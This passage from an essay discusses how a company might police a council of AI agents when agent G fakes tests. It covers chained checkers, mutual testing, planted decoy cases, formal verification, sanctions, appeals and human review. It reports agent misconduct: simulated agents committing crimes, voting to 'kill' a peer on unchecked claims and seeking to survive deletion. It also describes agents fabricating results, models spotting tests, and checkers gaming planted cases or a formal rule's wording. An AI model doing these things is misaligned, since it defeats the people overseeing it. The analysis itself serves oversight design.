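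Press reports disagree about which town this was. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* appears to place it in the mixed town, while the Romanian report *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual* places it in the Gemini town. The towns are easy to confuse because the same ten characters lived in every town and Gemini also powered Mira and Flora in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues mention neither the law nor the vote, but the mixed town fits their survival figures better, since seven agents died there and all ten in the Gemini town were still alive at the end. However, the company ran each town several times and published figures from one run, so the episode could have come from another.

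If Mira's vote was decisive and the threshold still counted all members, a rule barring members from voting on their own removal would have kept Mira in the town. Such a rule stops members from voting to save themselves, but Mira wanted to leave. A council can avoid this problem by letting members resign, which also means the others don't have to vote on a removal that nobody disputes.

Mira's vote doesn't show that agents in general are willing to be removed. In Rehm's ballots, one sentence was enough to make agents willing or unwilling, and Mira's prompt contained days of memories and diary entries. Mira's assigned role was to run social experiments on other agents, so its vote may also have been partly a performance of that role.

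The prompts also encouraged trouble. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and the instructions included punching and intimidation as ways to do so, while warning that violence was a crime. The prompt for the "conflict mediator" said that complacency was the enemy and that the agent should create conflict. Every town had the same prompts, so they can't explain why the towns turned out so differently. But they probably produced far more misconduct than a council maintaining a code library would see.

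The numbers also need caution, because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes in the mixed town, while the company's web page gives 352. Akkil and colleagues say the overall pattern in each town was consistent across runs, but they make no statistical claims about the models. They also used cheaper models instead of each developer's best. The researchers all work for Emergence AI, which sells AI software to businesses and has a commercial interest in the attention these stories attract.

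The company released a second study, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the company ran seven simulated worlds for 16 days and exposed the agents to phishing attacks and misinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When agents believed that humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

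Barkley doesn't say whether the false information concerned the agent that the others voted to kill, or whether that agent had broken any rule. If the agents condemned it because of a false report, this would be the clearest example yet of a group of agents convicting a member on an accusation nobody had checked. If the false information had nothing to do with the vote, the vote might have been justified. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need the accusation, the evidence each voter saw before voting, and a record of what the accused agent had done.

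## Who checks the checker

A council that suspects G can ask E to rerun the disputed tests. But E may be mistaken, careless or biased toward G, so somebody should check E's work. If F does it, F may be faulty too. Any checker may be faulty, and if every checker must be checked, the chain never ends. A council of seven soon runs out of members to do the checking.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) traces this problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. Earlier, a speaker in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz observes that no society has an infinite supply of guardians, yet many enforce their rules reasonably well.

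So in practice, something must end the chain of checkers. Members could check one another in a circle, the company could reward the checker for accuracy, a program could do the checking, or a person could make the final decision.

### Why a longer chain doesn't help

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, proves that even an endless chain of monitors fails if they care only about their own rewards and can make side deals. Under those conditions, adding two or three checkers to a council would not be enough. In the model, each monitor can investigate the one before it, which takes effort, do nothing, or make an accusation without investigating. A monitor that finds wrongdoing can also take a bribe to hide it.

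Suppose F discovers that E accused G without checking. E would pay any bribe up to its fine to keep F quiet, so F's reward for reporting E must be at least as large as that fine. But a large reward also tempts F to accuse E without checking. Some baseless accusations go undetected, so the fine for making one must be larger than the reward. The next monitor's reward must then be at least as large as F's fine, so rewards and fines increase with each added monitor.

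If 80 percent of baseless accusations are discovered, each reward must be at least 25 percent larger than the one before. The reward grows to nine times the original after ten links and 87 times after twenty, so no fixed budget can cover every possible chain.

In the basic model, only monitors that make accusations are investigated. Strulovici extends it to monitors that stay silent, but the proof then covers only investigations that find, on average, less than half of the wrongdoing. The proof also assumes that nobody reports out of principle, and Strulovici takes the result as a sign of how much institutions depend on people who do. Some AI agents may also report out of principle, since the Claude models in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues usually reported a cheating teammate for no reward. A council that relies on such agents is trusting its checkers' character, which is roughly Plato's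 answer to who checks the checker.

### Checking in a circle

Engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1960s, when they wanted digital systems to find their own faulty parts. In a model that Preparata, Metze and Chien published in 1967, the parts test one another. A working part always reports correctly whether the part it tested is faulty, but a faulty part's report may be right or wrong.

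If members A and B test each other and each calls the other faulty, their results don't show which one is lying.

Three members in a ring can, provided that at most one is faulty. Let A test B, B test C, and C test A:

| Faulty member | A's result for B | B's result for C | C's result for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A | Pass or fail | Pass | Fail |
| B | Fail | Pass or fail | Pass |
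| C | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail |

These rows contain seven sets of results, and no set appears in two rows. For example, if A fails B, B fails C and C passes A, B must be faulty. The only set missing from the table is three fails, which would show that at least two members are faulty.

To identify up to t faulty members, a council needs at least 2t + 1 members, and at least t others must test each member. The first condition rules out a tie. If three of six members are faulty, A, B and C can pass one another and fail the rest, while D, E and F do the same, and nobody can tell which group is honest. The second condition ensures that every faulty member has at least one honest tester. If two members may be faulty and only E tests G, a faulty E can report any result for G, and no other test would reveal whether G is also faulty.

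Meeting both conditions isn't always enough. Suppose A and B test each other, A also tests C, and at most one of the three is faulty. If A and B fail each other and A passes C, either A or B could be the faulty one. S. L. Hakimi and A. T. Amin proved in 1974 that the two conditions are sufficient if no two members test each other.

The council of seven can meet this requirement by arranging its members in a circle. If each member tests the next two, 14 tests will identify up to two faulty members. If each tests the next three, 21 tests will identify up to three, the most that seven members can handle. Without signed messages, a council this size could reach Byzantine agreement with at most two liars. The circle can tolerate three faulty members because the model assumes that someone honest collects the results.

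#### Larger networks

Identifying every agent as honest or faulty in a network of 1,000, with up to 100 faulty ones, would require 100 testers for each agent, or 100,000 tests altogether. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015) show in *Corruption Detection on Networks* that far fewer tests are enough to identify almost all the agents. The number of tests per agent can then stay fixed however large the network grows. Honest agents must outnumber faulty ones, and the tests must connect the network so well that no sizeable group is nearly cut off from the rest.

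The method is simple when neighbours test each other and honest agents have a comfortable majority. Two agents are linked if each passes the other. An honest agent never passes a faulty one, so every linked cluster is either entirely honest or entirely faulty. In a well-connected network, one cluster will contain more than half of all the agents, so it must be honest. Its members' reports then show whether nearly all the other agents are honest or faulty. With a very slim majority, identifying the honest agents is still possible in principle but may take impractically long to compute.

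The layout of the tests can matter more than the number of honest agents. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents, of which 100 are team leads and the rest work in teams of up to 100. Agents test only their own teammates and the leads. If all the leads and one whole team are faulty, about 98 percent of agents are still honest. But the faulty team can copy the honest ones by passing its own members and failing the leads, and the leads can give every team the same results. Any team could then be the faulty one, so the company can't be certain that any particular agent is honest unless teams also test each other.

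#### When every member has the same fault

In the classic model, honest testers never make mistakes, but language models do. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018) mentions earlier research on testers that err at random. Copies of one language model are a harder problem, because they can all have the same fault. If A, B and C all tend to accept forged logs, they may all pass one another, and the results will match those of a ring with no faulty members.

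Suppose each of seven members has a 10 percent chance of being faulty. If their faults are independent, the chance that four or more are faulty, too many for the circle to handle, is about 0.3 percent. If all seven run on one model and share its faults, the chance is 10 percent. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about supervisor models, which can inherit the biases of the agents they watch or fail together. It recommends more varied sources of oversight and a separation of powers among supervisors, but its argument is conceptual and includes no experiment.

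The company should therefore count models as well as members. If three members run on one model, two on another and two on a third, a flaw confined to one model affects at most three members, and the circle with 21 tests can still find them. Using several models helps less if models from different developers share the flaw, which may sometimes happen, since their errors are correlated.

### Rewarding an accurate checker

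Economists sometimes call an arrangement self-enforcing if nobody can gain by being the only one to depart from it. Hurwicz objects that this definition covers only moves the rules allow. A checker can also break the rules by skipping the check and inventing a result. Hurwicz argues that enforcement succeeds only if such illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones.

It is difficult to check the checker when only the checker knows whether it looked. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for the quality of its own monitoring. An earlier version, Rahman (2010), uses the example of a restaurant where Ann pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she offers a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, Bob can report that result without counting. If she pays him the same either way, he has no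 reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

Ann's solution is to take money from the till on some nights without telling Bob. She pays him for those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and for other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage.

The company could do the same with E. Suppose a check takes E one unit of effort, and the company plants faked tests in 10 percent of the changes. It rewards E with 10 units for flagging a planted fake and 1.11 units for passing an honest change.

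| What E does | Expected pay per change | Pay minus effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks and reports honestly | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 2 | 1 |
| Passes everything without looking | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 1 |
| Flags everything without looking | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1 |

At these rates, E loses nothing by checking, and slightly higher pay would make checking its best choice. If the company plants fakes in only 1 percent of changes, the reward for catching one rises to 100. Rahman acknowledges that the payments grow without limit as planted cases become rarer.

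This also lets Rahman answer the regress by showing that the company doesn't need a second checker to watch how E works. Suppose E finds a shortcut that saves effort. If the shortcut changes E's reports in any situation, planted cases can expose it, and the company can make it unprofitable. If it never changes them, E catches violations just as well as with the full check, so nobody needs to stop E from using it.

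Planting known cases to test checkers is common. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on the screens that inspectors watch. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality is already known. A company could give agents that catch planted fakes a heavier vote or a higher reliability score. Ye and Steinhardt score accusers by whether the checker agrees with them, and planted cases would let the company score the checker itself against known answers. These rewards work only if the agent responds to them. If it doesn't, the company can still replace a checker that misses planted fakes.

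#### Where the contract breaks down

Taken literally, Ann's offer means that Bob loses his wage if he reports a waiter for stealing from the till on a night when Ann took nothing. This problem doesn't arise in Rahman's model, because the threat of being caught keeps the worker honest. A council can't assume that the threat will be enough, so the company must investigate reports about changes it didn't tamper with. Those investigations require another checker, but only for the cases E flags.

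The scheme is also vulnerable to collusion. In Rahman's more general version, the principal secretly asks a worker to shirk from time to time, and the worker could warn the monitor. If the company asks G to submit a planted fake, G can tell E, who then no longer needs to check. Strulovici adds that the principal might also collude with the worker. The company can reduce the first risk by following Ann's example and planting the fakes itself, through an account that no member controls, but it must still keep the fakes secret and honour the payments.

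The most serious objection is that the checker may recognise planted cases. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are planted fakes, and E picks out nine of them by their style but also mistakes five of the other 90 changes for planted ones. E can then check these 14 changes and pass the remaining 86 unread. The company would measure a detection rate of 90 percent, but if the fakes among those 90 changes are no more likely than the rest to look planted, E would catch about 6 percent of them.

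Current models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This figure alone doesn't show that planted cases would fail, because a checker that suspects a test every time, including during real work, has a reason to check every change. According to Rahman, police departments have used the same effect, and officers who knew that some colleagues were informants, but not which ones, may have behaved better around all of them. The contract fails if the checker suspects planted cases more often than real ones, so the company needs to know both rates.

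A checker's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the checker does. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model flagged 43 percent of transcripts as cases where the agent had privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But, as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic says little about which way the behaviour changed or by how much.

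For the code library, the best planted fakes would be copies of real ones the council has already caught, with names and details changed, because new fakes written for the purpose may share a style that E can learn. The company also has to remove the planted fakes before anyone uses the code, without revealing them to E first.

### Letting a program do the checking

Hurwicz's simplest example of enforcement without guardians is a parking lot with spikes at the unauthorised exits. The spikes damage the tyres of anyone who leaves that way, and nobody can bribe them. A proof checker, such as Lean's, is a closer equivalent for agents, because the prover's reputation and motives don't affect its result.

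Most rules for agents are in ordinary language, which a proof checker can't read. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, use a language model to bridge the gap. Their system works in four steps:

1. The model breaks an instruction into small questions about what the agent did, such as the total cost of a trip.
2. Ordinary software reads the answers from structured records where it can, and the model extracts the rest.
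3. The system writes the answers and the rules as a program in Dafny, a language designed for mathematical verification.
4. A solver called Z3 determines whether the facts satisfy all the rules.

The model never gives an overall verdict. Zhou and colleagues expect it to be more reliable when judging single facts than several conditions at once. They compared the system with a model that judged the whole record directly and with one that could also write Python scripts to check the rules. All three used Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the average accuracy across records from seven agent models.

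| Test | Model judge | Model judge with Python | FormalJudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe use of tools (Agent-SafetyBench) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Following a user's conditions (VitaBench) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Detecting invented results (Deceivers) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

Zhou and colleagues give the average gain over model judges as 16.6 percent, slightly less than these figures imply. The gain was largest on the test closest to G's case, in which agents fabricate results instead of admitting failure. Within FormalJudge, a model with 7 billion parameters detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90 percent accuracy. Zhou and colleagues credit this to the solver, which uses only facts about actions and their results and ignores the agent's explanations. That would be useful in a council because plausible explanations make ordinary model judges more lenient.

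Zhou and colleagues decided which verdicts were correct by taking a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each judging every record three times. The accuracy figures therefore measure how often a formal checker agrees with a panel of models whose errors may be correlated, which is an unusual weakness in a study of who checks the checker. Claude Opus 4.5 was part of the panel, yet when judging alone it agreed with the majority only 60 to 66 percent of the time. The presentation of the records and the question must have mattered a good deal, so some of the formal checker's gain in accuracy may not come from formal logic.

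#### Translating the rule

FormalJudge's remaining errors come mainly from the language model, which can misread the instruction or extract a fact incorrectly. A solver can prove that the facts satisfy a formal rule, but it can't prove that the rule means what its author intended.

An example in the paper shows how easily this goes wrong. A user asks for a trip to Paris and says that, if they fly, the hotel must start on the day they arrive. The formal version requires the check-in date to be on or after the arrival date. It correctly rejects a hotel booked a day too early but would accept one booked three days late, leaving the traveller without a room for three nights.

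The council's rule that "every change needs a passing test" could likewise become "the test server has signed a record marked as passed", which an empty test like those on EvoMap could satisfy. An agent that can read the formal rule may also learn to satisfy its wording without serving its purpose. When Claude Opus 4.5 revised its work using FormalJudge's feedback, its safety score rose from 70.7 to 99.8 percent in three rounds. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but a score based on the same specification can't distinguish it from closer compliance with the wording. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help people design agents that satisfy a specification while pursuing hidden goals.

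A program doesn't escape the regress entirely, since somebody has to check the program. But a fixed program applies the same rule every time, so people can examine it once, before the council uses it. E may be careful one day and careless the next, so each of its verdicts could need review. A flaw in a fixed program also repeats every time, as with the grader in the DeepMind swarm. People can't review all of FormalJudge in advance, because a model translates each new instruction. A council with a few permanent rules could translate them once and have people review the result. Only the extraction of facts would then need checking in each case.

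### Giving a person the last word

The company can also end the chain by making one person's verdict final. Hurwicz thinks that functioning societies depend on "intervenors", people who support the rules and have enough power or respect to restrain lower-level guardians. He thinks such people exist but are rare. He argues that elections can help even without intervenors, because the people a rule protects can vote out officials who fail to enforce it.

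This moves the question from agents to people. The person may be biased towards a productive agent or want to hide the company's own mistakes, so someone else has to be able to correct them. Bodies with the power to override a council face the same problem. People have some advantages as the last checkers, since they don't run on G's model and are already accountable to courts, employers and professional rules. But a long history of police corruption shows that such institutions don't remove the need for another checker.

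People are also slow at checking agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economics and law of delegation, which developed around human employees and representatives, to AI agents. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on agents that act very quickly and at large scale, and whose decisions people can't interpret. Kolt proposes new technical and legal infrastructure, which is still largely a plan.

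A person can keep the workload manageable by reviewing a random sample of the checker's verdicts. For example, if the council's checker gives 1,000 verdicts a week, the person might review 20 of them.

| The checker's mistakes | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 of 1,000 verdicts | 88% |
| 10 of 1,000 verdicts | 18% |
| 1 of 1,000 verdicts | 2% |

Sampling works well for finding careless checkers, but it is likely to miss one that lies only once, in the case that matters most to it. The company should therefore add every case that could end in removal to the person's list.

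This works only if the person examines the original records. In practice, a model may summarize them and the person may approve whatever it recommends, which makes the model the real checker. AISI reports that developers typically have one frontier agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, and that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. A person who depends on such a monitor will also miss the problems it fails to detect.

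### What combining them achieves

Each way of stopping the chain takes something for granted:

| Way to stop the chain | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| Mutual testing | Fewer than half the members are faulty at once, and somebody collects the results honestly |
| Planted cases | The checker can't tell them from real ones and responds to the reward, and whoever plants them keeps the secret |
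| A program | The formal rule matches the intended one, and the facts it receives are true |
| A person | The person is honest, has enough time and sees the original evidence |

Combining the methods can replace some of these assumptions with ones that are easier to meet. If members sign and publish their test results, anybody can count them, so the circle needs signatures that nobody can forge instead of an honest collector. The circle can also use planted cases to estimate how many members are faulty, instead of assuming a number. A person who compares a sample of a program's verdicts with the written rule may find errors in how the rule was translated into the program.

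But most of these repairs depend on other assumptions in the table. If faulty members recognise planted cases, they will all pass, and the company will believe it has an honest majority when it doesn't. If the person reads only a model's summary, the sample may never reveal the translation error.

The benefit of several checks also depends on how independent they are. If the same model tests its peers, translates the rules and writes the summaries, a single flaw could get past all three, and a fourth check with that model would add little.

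Combining checks therefore lets the company choose what to trust unchecked, though it must still trust something. For the charge against G, a short program on a test server that no member controls is better than E's judgment, because people can read the whole program and G can't change its result by arguing. Members can then examine what the program can't, such as whether the tests were worth running, and a person can review the records in any case that might lead to G's removal. The company still has to trust whoever controls the server.

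## Sanctions, appeals and outside authority

Whoever controls the company's servers also controls whether the council's verdicts take effect. If the council votes to suspend G but G's password still works, G can keep adding code to the library. The vote to create a new agent in Emergence World was likewise recorded but not carried out.

### Making a verdict take effect

The council could ask G to stop, or ask the other members to ignore its work. Blocking G at the server is more reliable because it works even if G objects. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this when agents from several organisations deal with one another. Its design, AULA (Autonomy Under Law Architecture), registers each agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. The agent holds a credential, a digital pass that proves what it is allowed to do, and a checkpoint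 inspects each legally significant act before it goes ahead.

Withdrawing G's authority would take four steps:

1. A central system cancels G's credential and every credential derived from it, including those of any agents working under G.
2. G's own checkpoint receives the cancellation and refuses its further acts.
3. Checkpoints at other organisations also receive it and refuse to deal with G.
4. A log records when G's authority ended and when G actually stopped.

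A checkpoint that misses the message will accept G's credential until it expires. If credentials last an hour, G could keep acting for up to an hour. Renewing them every five minutes would shorten this period, but then a brief failure of the renewal system would stop honest members too. A company that has presented an agent as authorised may also be legally required to honour the agent's deals with outsiders who haven't heard that its authority has ended.

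The code library needs only a much simpler system because one company owns the server and all seven agents. The server only has to check a list of suspended members before it accepts a change. The verdict should also cover G's earlier work, since suspending G leaves its untested code in the library.

### From a warning to removal

The council's penalties differ in how easily it can undo them.

| Sanction | What happens to G | What enforces it | Can the council undo it? |
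| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Its next violation brings a heavier penalty | Members who check G's record before setting a penalty | Yes |
| Reduced permissions | It can propose changes, but another member must test and add them | The server | Yes |
| Suspension | It can't submit code or vote for a week | The server | Partly, since G has missed a week of work and votes |
| Removal | It loses its seat and its credential | The server, and whoever admits new members | Only if the company has kept G's memory and settings |

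Starting with light penalties, as the communities Ostrom studied did, protects members that have made a mistake or that the council has misjudged. Suppose the council has a 5 percent chance each month of finding against an honest member, through an accident or an error, and a 50 percent chance of finding against a deliberate offender. If the council removes members at the first finding, an honest member has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year. If it waits for the third finding, the chance is 98 percent. Only 2 percent of offenders would last a year under the three-finding rule, but offenders would stay for an average of six months instead of two.

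Immediate removal makes more sense when one violation can do more harm than the loss of an innocent member, for example if G has hidden a security hole in the code. The council can still use graduated penalties but start with a heavier one for serious charges. If the first penalty were always a warning, a member could treat it as permission to break the rule once.

Reduced permissions suit G's case well because G can't fake tests that another member has to run, and the library still benefits from G's work. Blycha and colleagues likewise suggest narrowing an agent's permissions when shutting it down would cause a significant loss. In their design, contracts can also give the parties time to remedy a breach before the agent loses its authority.

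### Punishing an agent that forgets or has copies

A penalty can deter an agent by making it expect a loss if it breaks the rule, and can incapacitate it by taking away its ability to break the rule again.

If G keeps no memory between tasks, last week's suspension won't affect what it does today unless somebody mentions it in G's instructions. But a threat can work without memory. An agent that reads "faked tests bring a week's suspension" might be honest from the start, provided it believes the threat and cares about working next week. Neither is certain. One convert in the DeepMind swarm took the threat for a bluff, and a single sentence changed how willing the fishery agents were to be removed.

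Incapacitation works regardless of what G remembers or wants, but it has to cover every copy. If three copies of G have separate passwords, suspending one lets the other two keep working. In AULA, an unregistered copy has no valid credential of its own, and G's old credential stops working for any copy once the cancellation has arrived. The registrar can also turn away an owner whose earlier agents have lost their authority, which makes it harder to return under a new name.

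Replacing G with a fresh copy could bring the problem back, so the company first needs to find out why G faked its tests. If G's memory contains notes on how to fake them, a copy without those notes may be safe. If the cause is in G's instructions, the company has to rewrite them. If the model itself tends to fake tests, suspending G does little about other members that run on the same model.

*AgentCity* avoids some of these difficulties by punishing the agent's human owner, who remembers the penalty and can change the agent. Owners put down a deposit, and the penalties run from a warning to the loss of some of the deposit to freezing the agent. The threat deters a self-interested owner if

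chance of detection × deposit × share forfeited > gain from cheating

Suppose cheating would earn an owner 30 credits, the chance of detection is 50 percent and an offender forfeits 60 percent of its deposit. The deposit then has to exceed 100 credits for cheating to lose money on average. If the chance of detection is only 10 percent, it has to exceed 500, which might keep out honest owners with little money. An owner who is willing to lose the deposit can still cheat until the system catches its agent.

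Fines would achieve nothing in the code library, because the same company owns all seven agents and would be paying itself. The council has to rely on restricting G, and the company has to fix whatever made G cheat.

### Who hears an appeal

An appeal is useful only if the second decision is likely to correct mistakes in the first. Suppose the council convicts 3 percent of the innocent members it tries, all of them appeal, and the appeal judges are right 80 percent of the time. If the judges' errors are independent of the council's, the wrongful conviction rate falls to 0.6 percent. If the judges run on the same models as the council, and repeat its verdict in half of cases while judging the rest independently, the rate falls only to 1.8 percent.

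The independent judges would also clear a fifth of the guilty members that appealed. G should therefore need specific grounds for an appeal, such as new evidence or a voter that should have sat out, and not just ask for another vote on the same facts. The appeal should go to agents from another project, running on different models, or to a person if the penalty is serious.

If the council wrongly clears G, G has no reason to appeal, so the mistake will stand unless A also has the right to ask for a review. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, found signs of this weakness in a medical safety system. Up to three agents assess a case first, and any of them can refer it to a second tier of up to two agents, which can refer it to a single agent at the top. Removing the first tier reduced safety more than removing either of the others, probably because higher tiers rarely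 see a danger that the first tier misses, though removing the first tier also removed the most agents.

Kim and colleagues also found that putting their strongest models in the first tier was almost as safe as using them in every tier, while putting the weakest models first was less safe, so the company shouldn't save its best checker for appeals.

### Five proposed constitutions

Several researchers have designed whole systems of government for agents, with separate branches to make rules, carry them out and judge breaches. The designs differ most in how much they leave to people.

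In *AgentCity*, agents vote on the rules for their shared work, software carries them out, and a human Override Panel acts as judge. The panel needs at least five members, none of them linked to an agent involved. It can freeze and unfreeze operations, order sanctions and amend the constitution. Software can also freeze a suspect agent immediately, so the agent doesn't keep running while the panel decides. Agents can't change the procedures for making rules or how the system scores their reputations.

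The same panel can amend the constitution and punish breaches of it, which is odd for a design based on the separation of powers. The fines also help pay for "governance rewards". If the panel's members receive any of that money, they profit from finding agents guilty, much as the physicians in Bonham's Case seem to have done.

The design's main experiments were still running when its description appeared, so there is no evidence yet that it works. The experiments involve 200 agents, and halfway through, the researchers add 15 hostile ones, five of which vote as a bloc. A program with fixed rules stands in for the human panel, so even a good result would show little about how well people would judge.

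Ruan (2026), AgentCity's lead author, describes a related design in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. A charter defines misconduct, and an independent branch checks an agent's work before any irreversible step. Disputes can go to a "Judicial DAO" (decentralised autonomous organisation). After a violation, enforcement agents collect the records and an institution imposes sanctions. A political body then updates the rules for everyone, and finally the offender loses its deposit and its payments. A council that copied this sequence would have to base the final penalty on the old rules, not the updated ones. Ruan works through an international payment on paper, which shows how the parts fit together but doesn't test them.

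*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's argument that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue shared goals, hold its members together and pass on its values. Dividing each of these tasks into four gives sixteen institutions, including a judicial one and one that enforces rules through graduated sanctions. Ruan used them as a checklist for OpenClaw, a large network of independently run agents, and found that it had at most 19 percent of the 64 expected functions. The figure measures what OpenClaw lacks by Parsons's standard, but it doesn't show whether adding the missing institutions would help.

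*Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI fills all three branches of government. Agents negotiate on behalf of a mobile network's customers, and a judicial agent responds to untrustworthy messages with warnings and fines. On a private 5G network, the system raised broadband capacity by 37 percent and cut delays for urgent traffic by 73 percent compared with a fixed allocation. Agoran is the only one of the five designs with results from a working system. But these figures mostly reflect flexible negotiation and don't measure whether the judicial agent fined the right agents.

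In AULA, people write most of the judgments in advance as contract terms, which the checkpoints apply. A supercomputer simulation of AULA has not yet produced results. Blycha and colleagues cite tests of a simpler layer of outside rules, which narrowed the spread in ten models' refusal rates from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. Those tests support putting rules outside the model, but they covered how models answer questions and did not address how to discipline agents.

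| Design | Makes the rules | Carries them out | Judges | Reserved to people | Tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AgentCity* | Agents, by vote | Software | A human panel | The constitution, procedures and sanctions | Experiments running, no main results |
| Ruan's social contract | A legislative branch, under a charter | Agents in secure computing environments | An independent branch, then the Judicial DAO | Human governance is a stated aim | No, only a case on paper |
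| Ruan's sixteen institutions | A legislative institution | An executive institution | A judicial institution | The values that limit the rules | No, only used as a checklist |
| Agoran | Agents that look up regulations and contracts | Agents that direct the network | Agents that warn, fine or give credits | Stating each customer's goals | Yes, for network performance only |
| AULA | People, through contracts and existing law | Automatic checkpoints | Checkpoints, then people and courts | Hard cases and any increase in an agent's authority | Simulation running, no results |

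### For and against a human backstop

Some decisions are hard to leave to the council's own members. They can lift a mistaken suspension, but nobody can restore a memory that the company has deleted without a backup. Members that write their own rules could also legalise their own offences. A majority that fakes tests, for example, could vote to stop requiring them. And when most of the council is under suspicion, there is no impartial majority to try the case. *AgentCity* then depends on its human panel, and has no defence if the panel is corrupt too.

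The main objection to human review is that people can't keep up. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that the volume of work can overwhelm human oversight. At ten minutes per case, 100 cases a day would take one reviewer nearly 17 hours. A panel of five would need more than 83 hours in total if each member reviewed every case. Reviewers also see only what the agents and their tools have recorded, so a forged log can mislead people too.

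Too many cases can also turn review into a habit. Blycha and colleagues, summarising the Australian report, describe reviewers who defer to the machine, tire of making decisions and approve by reflex. AULA has some protections against this. An agent can't hide a case from its reviewer, too many referrals automatically reduce the agent's permissions or bring in a second approver, and every approval carries a person's name. Blycha and colleagues accept that none of this guarantees careful thought. A named reviewer may approve whatever the council recommends because that seems easier to defend.

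In the medical study, the tiered system on its own beat the alternatives on four of five safety tests, by up to 8.2 percentage points. Kim and colleagues then tested what people add by recruiting six doctors to judge 20 triage cases, which involve deciding who gets treatment first. Adding the doctors' feedback raised the system's accuracy from 40 to 60 percent. If those figures cover all 20 cases, the gain is only four cases, but it suggests people can correct mistakes that several layers of agents missed.

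The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed human review (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less on whether the system's advice was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on whether it had dealt with the safety risks (−0.10). People may find it easier to agree on which cases need a person than on what the person should decide, which is a reason to have more than one person review a removal.

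In the study, the system mostly asked for human help when it rated the risk as high, even if its agents were confident. This is a sensible rule for a council's removals, because similar agents can be unanimous and wrong. Kim and colleagues also had the doctors record their own decisions before seeing the system's, to keep their judgments independent. A company could do the same to discourage approval by habit.

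I think the objections are good reasons not to send every case to people, but they don't rule out human review of the few decisions that matter most. A council of seven should rarely need to remove a member. If it starts recommending dozens of removals a week, the company should pause the council and find out why rather than hire more reviewers.

The council also needn't wait for a person in an emergency. Blycha and colleagues suggest training a model on a reviewer's past decisions, so that the model can restrict an agent at machine speed but never give the agent more authority. The council could follow the same principle by suspending G immediately and leaving removal to people. A wrongful restriction does harm too, so the suspension should expire unless somebody confirms it.

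Who can act as the final authority depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. If one organisation runs every agent, it can overrule the council itself. If several organisations share a system, none of them controls the others' agents, so they have to agree on rules, and preferably a judge, before a dispute arises. The open internet has no central authority. AgentCity and AULA are mainly attempts to supply the common authority that is missing when agents have different owners, which is why the code library can do without most of their mechanisms.

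### Which parts of G's case should leave the council

The company can divide the case according to how much harm a wrong decision would do and whether the members can judge it fairly.

| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep G's disputed changes out of the library | The server, as soon as A files its report | It is quick and easy to undo |
| Decide whether G broke the rule | A program that checks for signed test records, or the council if the records don't settle it | The program can't be persuasive or biased |
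| Warn G, reduce its permissions or suspend it for up to a week | The members with no stake in the case | They know the work and can correct a mistake |
| Hear G's appeal against a suspension | Agents from another project, on different models | They are less likely to repeat the council's mistakes |
| Remove G | People at the company, on the council's recommendation | The damage may be hard to undo |
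| Delete G's memory or retire its model | People at the company | Deletion is permanent, and retiring the model could affect other members |
| Change the rule on faked tests | The council proposes, and people approve | Members may be protecting themselves |
| Try a case in which fewer than four members have no stake | An outside panel | The council can't provide enough impartial judges |

Suppose the test server has no record of G's tests. The council suspends G for a week, then has another member test G's changes for a month. G appeals, saying it ran the tests on a second machine. The outside agents ask for that machine's signed record. G can't produce one, so the suspension stands.

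If the council later proves two more violations, it can recommend removal. Two people at the company then read the original records and write down their conclusions before they see how the council voted. If they disagree, a third person decides. Until then, G keeps its seat but can't add code to the library. If the reviewers confirm the removal, the server cancels G's credential, and the company keeps a copy of G's memory until the appeal period ends.
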